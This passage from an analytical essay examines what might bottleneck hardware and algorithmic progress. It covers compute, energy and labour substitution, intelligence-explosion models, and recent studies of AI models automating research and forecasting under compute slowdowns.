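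Erdil suggests that returns are often close to 1, though he admits there is no good reason to expect this in advance. He also points out that the argument applies only to someone who controls both kinds of spending, such as an AI company choosing between buying more chips and hiring more researchers. A developer of SAT solvers cannot invest in Moore's law and has to use the chips that demand from the rest of the world has paid for.

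The estimates of returns do not support a general rule either. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year in both chip making and linear programming, yet chips improved three times as fast. Differences in effort also explain little of why some technologies improve faster than others. Demand can account for the rise in research effort, and it may explain why progress lasted so long. Hardware seems to have improved so fast mostly because its return to research was unusually high.

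Riedel proposes that the speed of human learning and communication determines how fast technology improves. But in the research model this speed is part of the constant c, which does not appear in the formula for steady growth. If researchers everywhere suddenly began to communicate twice as fast, progress would speed up for some years, but improvements would then become harder to find and the rate would gradually return to λg_R/β. Communication would have to keep getting faster to raise the rate permanently.

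The exception is the case where extra effort does not help and improvements never get harder to find, so λ and β are both zero and the growth rate is c. This is close to Riedel's picture of fields that advance about as fast as humans can manage. The record for chips is consistent with this, because density grew at the same rate while effort rose 18-fold. The Stockfish estimates count against it, because more testing went with faster progress. Also, c would have to be much higher for chips than for candles, and to have jumped in the 1940s, so the proposal would still need another cause to explain these differences.

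### Whether there is a coincidence to explain

The last possible explanation is that the rates match mainly because of what people measured and how they measured it. This fits the variation between problems better than the other explanations do. People report the algorithms that improved quickly, and experiments cannot measure gains that are too large. Analysts can also choose from many comparisons, which give different results. For the median textbook algorithm, the ratio of the algorithmic rate to the hardware rate rises from 0.17 to 0.72 as the input grows from a thousand items to a billion. For AI, published estimates of the ratio range from 1.3 to 12.

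Hanson's factor of two makes a match even easier. If hardware grows by 41 percent a year, algorithms that improve by anything from about 19 to 99 percent a year would match it. An algorithm that a commercially important field has worked on for decades has a fair chance of improving at a rate in that range without any link to hardware.

The measurement explanation does not account for why progress in computing was so fast or why it began in the 1940s. It also does not easily account for the slowdown in linear programming, where algorithms and serial hardware slowed at about the same time and by similar proportions. This could be a coincidence, but a hardware-led explanation would predict it. However, simplex methods began to improve again from about 2015 although clock speeds had not recovered, which fits the hardware-led explanation less well.

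## Bottlenecks that could slow both

A bottleneck is an input so scarce and hard to replace that adding more of the other inputs helps little. Shortages of electricity and factories slow hardware first, while a shortage of compute for experiments slows algorithms first. Both kinds of progress also need skilled people, money and time for tests. If AI takes over much of the research, skilled people may no longer be scarce, and the pace of progress will depend on the inputs that are still scarce.

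### Limits on hardware

Cunningham and colleagues cite 3.3-fold annual growth in AI computing capacity. Better chips account for only a small part of it, since computation per dollar and per joule grows about 1.4-fold each year. The remaining factor of 2.3 has to come from buyers spending more money and using more electricity. For capacity to keep growing at this rate for five years, spending and electricity use would each have to grow about 70-fold.

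Supply cannot easily expand at that rate. A factory for advanced chips costs more than $10 billion and takes years to build. Data centres also need sites and power connections, and local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. The cancelled projects were worth $85 billion over three years.

Memory limits how much of a chip's speed programs can use, because bandwidth has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. At the rates given earlier for Nvidia's datacentre chips, the number of operations a program must perform on each byte it fetches from memory to keep the chip busy doubles about every two and a half years.

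The physical limit on energy is much further away. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. A B200 chip, which draws about 1,000 watts, uses 4.4 × 10^-13 joules for each 16-bit operation, enough to erase 150 million bits at the limit. If each operation had to erase 500 bits, chips could still become about 300,000 times as efficient, which would take nearly 40 years if efficiency improved by 40 percent a year. Engineers will probably hit practical limits sooner, because moving data along wires also takes energy.

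### Limits on algorithms

Some algorithms cannot get much better, however much money goes into research on them. A program that sorts a million names by comparing them needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. Ordinary methods need about 20 million, so a better method could save at most 8 percent. The limit exists because a list of n names has n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program must be able to distinguish all of them. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. For about half of the textbook problems, algorithms have also reached the best possible growth rate.

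No similar proof limits the training of neural networks as a whole, but parts of the process have obvious ceilings. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a process with two necessary steps that use equal resources. If AI reduces one step's use to zero, the process becomes only twice as efficient. They expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", which end when the neglected step uses nearly all the resources.

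The more immediate limit for AI developers is compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model.

### People, money and waiting time

Steady progress in chips has required more and more researchers, and AI companies have expanded their staff much faster than chip makers did. Even if it only doubled its staff each year, a company with 1,000 employees would have 32,000 after five years. Hardware and algorithm research also depend on some of the same investors and engineers, so a fall in AI spending could slow both.

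More people and money do little to shorten a series of tests that have to happen in sequence. If a project alternates two weeks of thinking with two weeks of testing, instant thinking would only halve its length. Chip designers wait weeks for a factory to make their chips, and AI developers may wait months for a large model to finish training. More machines let them test more ideas at once, but they still have to wait for one result before designing a test that depends on it.

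### Replacing compute with researchers

How badly a shortage of compute would slow algorithm research depends on how well more or better researchers could make up for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a cost-cutting company raises its compute per researcher by σ percent. With equal weights on labour L and compute C, research effort is

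R = (½ × L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.5 this becomes R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C). With one unit of each, R is 1. If L then grows without limit while C stays at 1, 1/L approaches 0 and R approaches 2, so unlimited labour at most doubles research effort. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(L × C), and R grows without limit as L does.

| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
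|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

The weights matter too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 and gives labour a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending in general. A hundred times the labour would then raise effort 25-fold instead of tenfold. If the elasticity were 0.5, that weight would raise the ceiling on effort from 2 to 3.3 times its starting level.

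Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI laboratories. They collected 27 company-years of data on wages, staff numbers, compute prices and compute use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From this they estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means that labour and compute replace each other easily.

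They then counted experiments instead of operations, assuming that useful experiments must be close in size to the company's largest models. Those models grew so quickly that a full-sized experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as each operation became cheaper. The companies kept paying for such experiments instead of replacing them with staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

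Suppose a company's research compute and its largest training run both grow 1,000-fold. In the first calculation, it has 1,000 times as much compute for research, but in the second it can run no more full-sized experiments than before. Whitfill and Wu did not know which calculation was right, and their data could hardly settle the question. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-sized experiments in advance, so the second estimate reflects little more than how staff numbers changed with prices.

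Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much progress they would make with twice as much of either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a similar survey question, which asked OpenAI's researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its staff. If the elasticity is 1 and the two losses are equally bad, compute has a weight of 0.59 and labour 0.41. But the elasticity can't be estimated from these answers, because it depends on how the relative value of compute and labour changes as one becomes scarce.

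### Accelerating progress on fixed hardware

Once AI can do all the work of a researcher, better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, who can improve the algorithms further. Whether this loop accelerates depends on the elasticity and on λ/β, the return to research in the model used earlier. Under Whitfill and Wu's conditions, acceleration requires a return above 1 if the elasticity is above 1, and a return above 2 if the elasticity is exactly 1 and the weights are equal. Of the earlier estimates for software, those for linear programming (1.1), computer vision (1.4) and SAT (3.5) exceed 1, but only the one for SAT exceeds 2. If the elasticity is below 1, progress accelerates only if ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers alone would then be enough to cause an explosion.

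Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that acceleration is likely in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months, and that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. They measure effort by the number of human researchers. Compute also grew quickly, so this comparison probably overstates how much researchers achieve on their own.

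A fixed stock of chips would limit experiments, and training each new model could take months. One reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for experiments and training runs. If efficiency triples in a year, a developer can repeat a 12-week training run in four weeks on the same chips. This is convincing if researchers can learn enough from experiments that are small or no larger than earlier ones. But if a developer uses the better algorithms to train a stronger model on all the same chips, a full-sized test takes as long as before.

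Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how strong the loop is now. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A one-point gain requires about 17 percent more effective compute. If the return to research is 1, progress can sustain its own acceleration only if each point raises research productivity by more than 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025. That is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

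The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which Cunningham and colleagues assume is threefold a year. If it were tenfold, Ho's personal best guess, the return would be about 2 and the threshold about 7 percent, below the estimated 9 percent. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the benefit of each point to grow as models improve.

Some algorithmic improvements would be worth little without larger machines, and this dependence on scale could weaken the loop. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, compute limits how far better algorithms can raise capability, and past that limit further discoveries have no effect until compute grows. But researchers may have found so many scale-dependent algorithms because they expected compute to grow, in which case they might find other kinds if growth stopped. Forethought adds that larger machines may make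 good algorithms easier to recognise, since even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM at today's scale. Past progress is therefore a poor guide to what researchers could discover on a fixed but very large stock of chips.

### The tasks AI cannot do

AI can do some research tasks but not others, and the tasks it can't do may hold back the rest. The case for acceleration assumes that AI can replace researchers completely. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models research as a set of tasks that either people or machines can perform. The gain from AI depends on the share of tasks it can do, how cost-effective it is at them, and how much slow tasks delay the research as a whole.

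The table applies his formula with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks and a fixed budget. Progress is 1 when AI costs the same as people for the same work.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI 100 times as cost-effective as people | AI at no cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 84 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit |

If AI can do half the tasks and is already 100 times as cost-effective as people, making it more cost-effective hardly speeds up research. A further 1 percent improvement speeds it up by only 0.09 percent, because just 9 percent of the budget is spent on AI. Extending AI to 90 percent of tasks would speed up research more than eightfold.

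Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) used a similar model for the whole economy, in which the slowest tasks hold back growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) applies nearly the same mechanics to AI research with a fixed number of people and chips. AI has to become able to do more tasks, because the tasks left to people hold back progress. It also has to do more work per unit of compute, because otherwise the same chips are spread over more tasks. Progress accelerates only if the return to research exceeds 1 for both capability and efficiency.

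Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the range of tasks (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerated in 49 percent of simulations, from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. But the model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. A shortage of compute for their experiments could stop the acceleration even when both conditions hold.

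### AI as the researcher

AI could ease that shortage by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on one H100 chip, with 40 hours of computing time per run. At least two human experts attempted each problem with the same coding agent and computing budget, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt.

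The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same results (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Since the speed of a single AI chip doubles about every 1.4 years, this saving equals about 20 months of hardware progress. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, but their final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

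More thinking also seemed to replace some compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think longer between experiments, the computing time it needed fell by a factor of 1.38. The interval for that estimate, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no saving, and total cost rose by 53 percent. This supports an elasticity above zero, but only for small experiments with quick, reliable scores.

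Real research rarely provides such scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though the difference was not statistically significant. Models also judged results less carefully than the best experts, who first measured how much a score varied between identical runs. None of the models' 540 final submissions contained a newly invented component, but neither did the experts' submissions, so the problems may not have called for invention. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and did not test whether AI can decide what is worth studying.

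Tests on everyday research work show larger gaps. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. The leading models scored 65 percent on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

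At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of tasks in writing the software that runs finished models. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of task agents can reliably complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. By Benjamin Jones's reasoning, the weakest skills matter most, so rapid gains in other skills may do little to speed up overall progress.

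Replacing human researchers with AI would also help test the explanations for why hardware and algorithms have improved at similar rates. If human learning and communication set the pace of both, as Riedel suggested, both should speed up, although new chips would still have to wait for factories. If compute sets the pace, algorithmic progress would fall back to a rate that depends on hardware and spending once the AI researchers had learned what they could from the available machines. A lasting acceleration in algorithmic progress without faster growth in compute would therefore count against the hardware-led explanation. This has not yet been tested, because developers' compute has kept growing rapidly while AI has taken on more of the research.

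### Forecasts under a compute slowdown

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that compute limits algorithm research and that extra labour makes no difference. They forecast the length of software tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew exponentially. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, so the doubling time becomes 14 months.

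They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50 percent success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 if the old trend continued. Models would reach 80 percent seven years later than the trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder targets because less of the progress towards them happens before the slowdown.

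To check their assumption that task length rises as a power of training compute, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, each trained with similar methods. The assumption roughly held, though task length levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The dates may be too late, since more recent estimates that Tadepalli cites put the doubling time at four to seven months.

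Forecasts in which AI improves research on its own give much earlier dates. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate of how fast AI models are learning to choose experiments into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts the automation of AI research, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend will continue and that models will improve as fast at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.

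They also added their result to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. With a fully automated laboratory, progress sustained its own acceleration under most plausible assumptions. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained its acceleration under fewer of those assumptions, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30 percent of spending.
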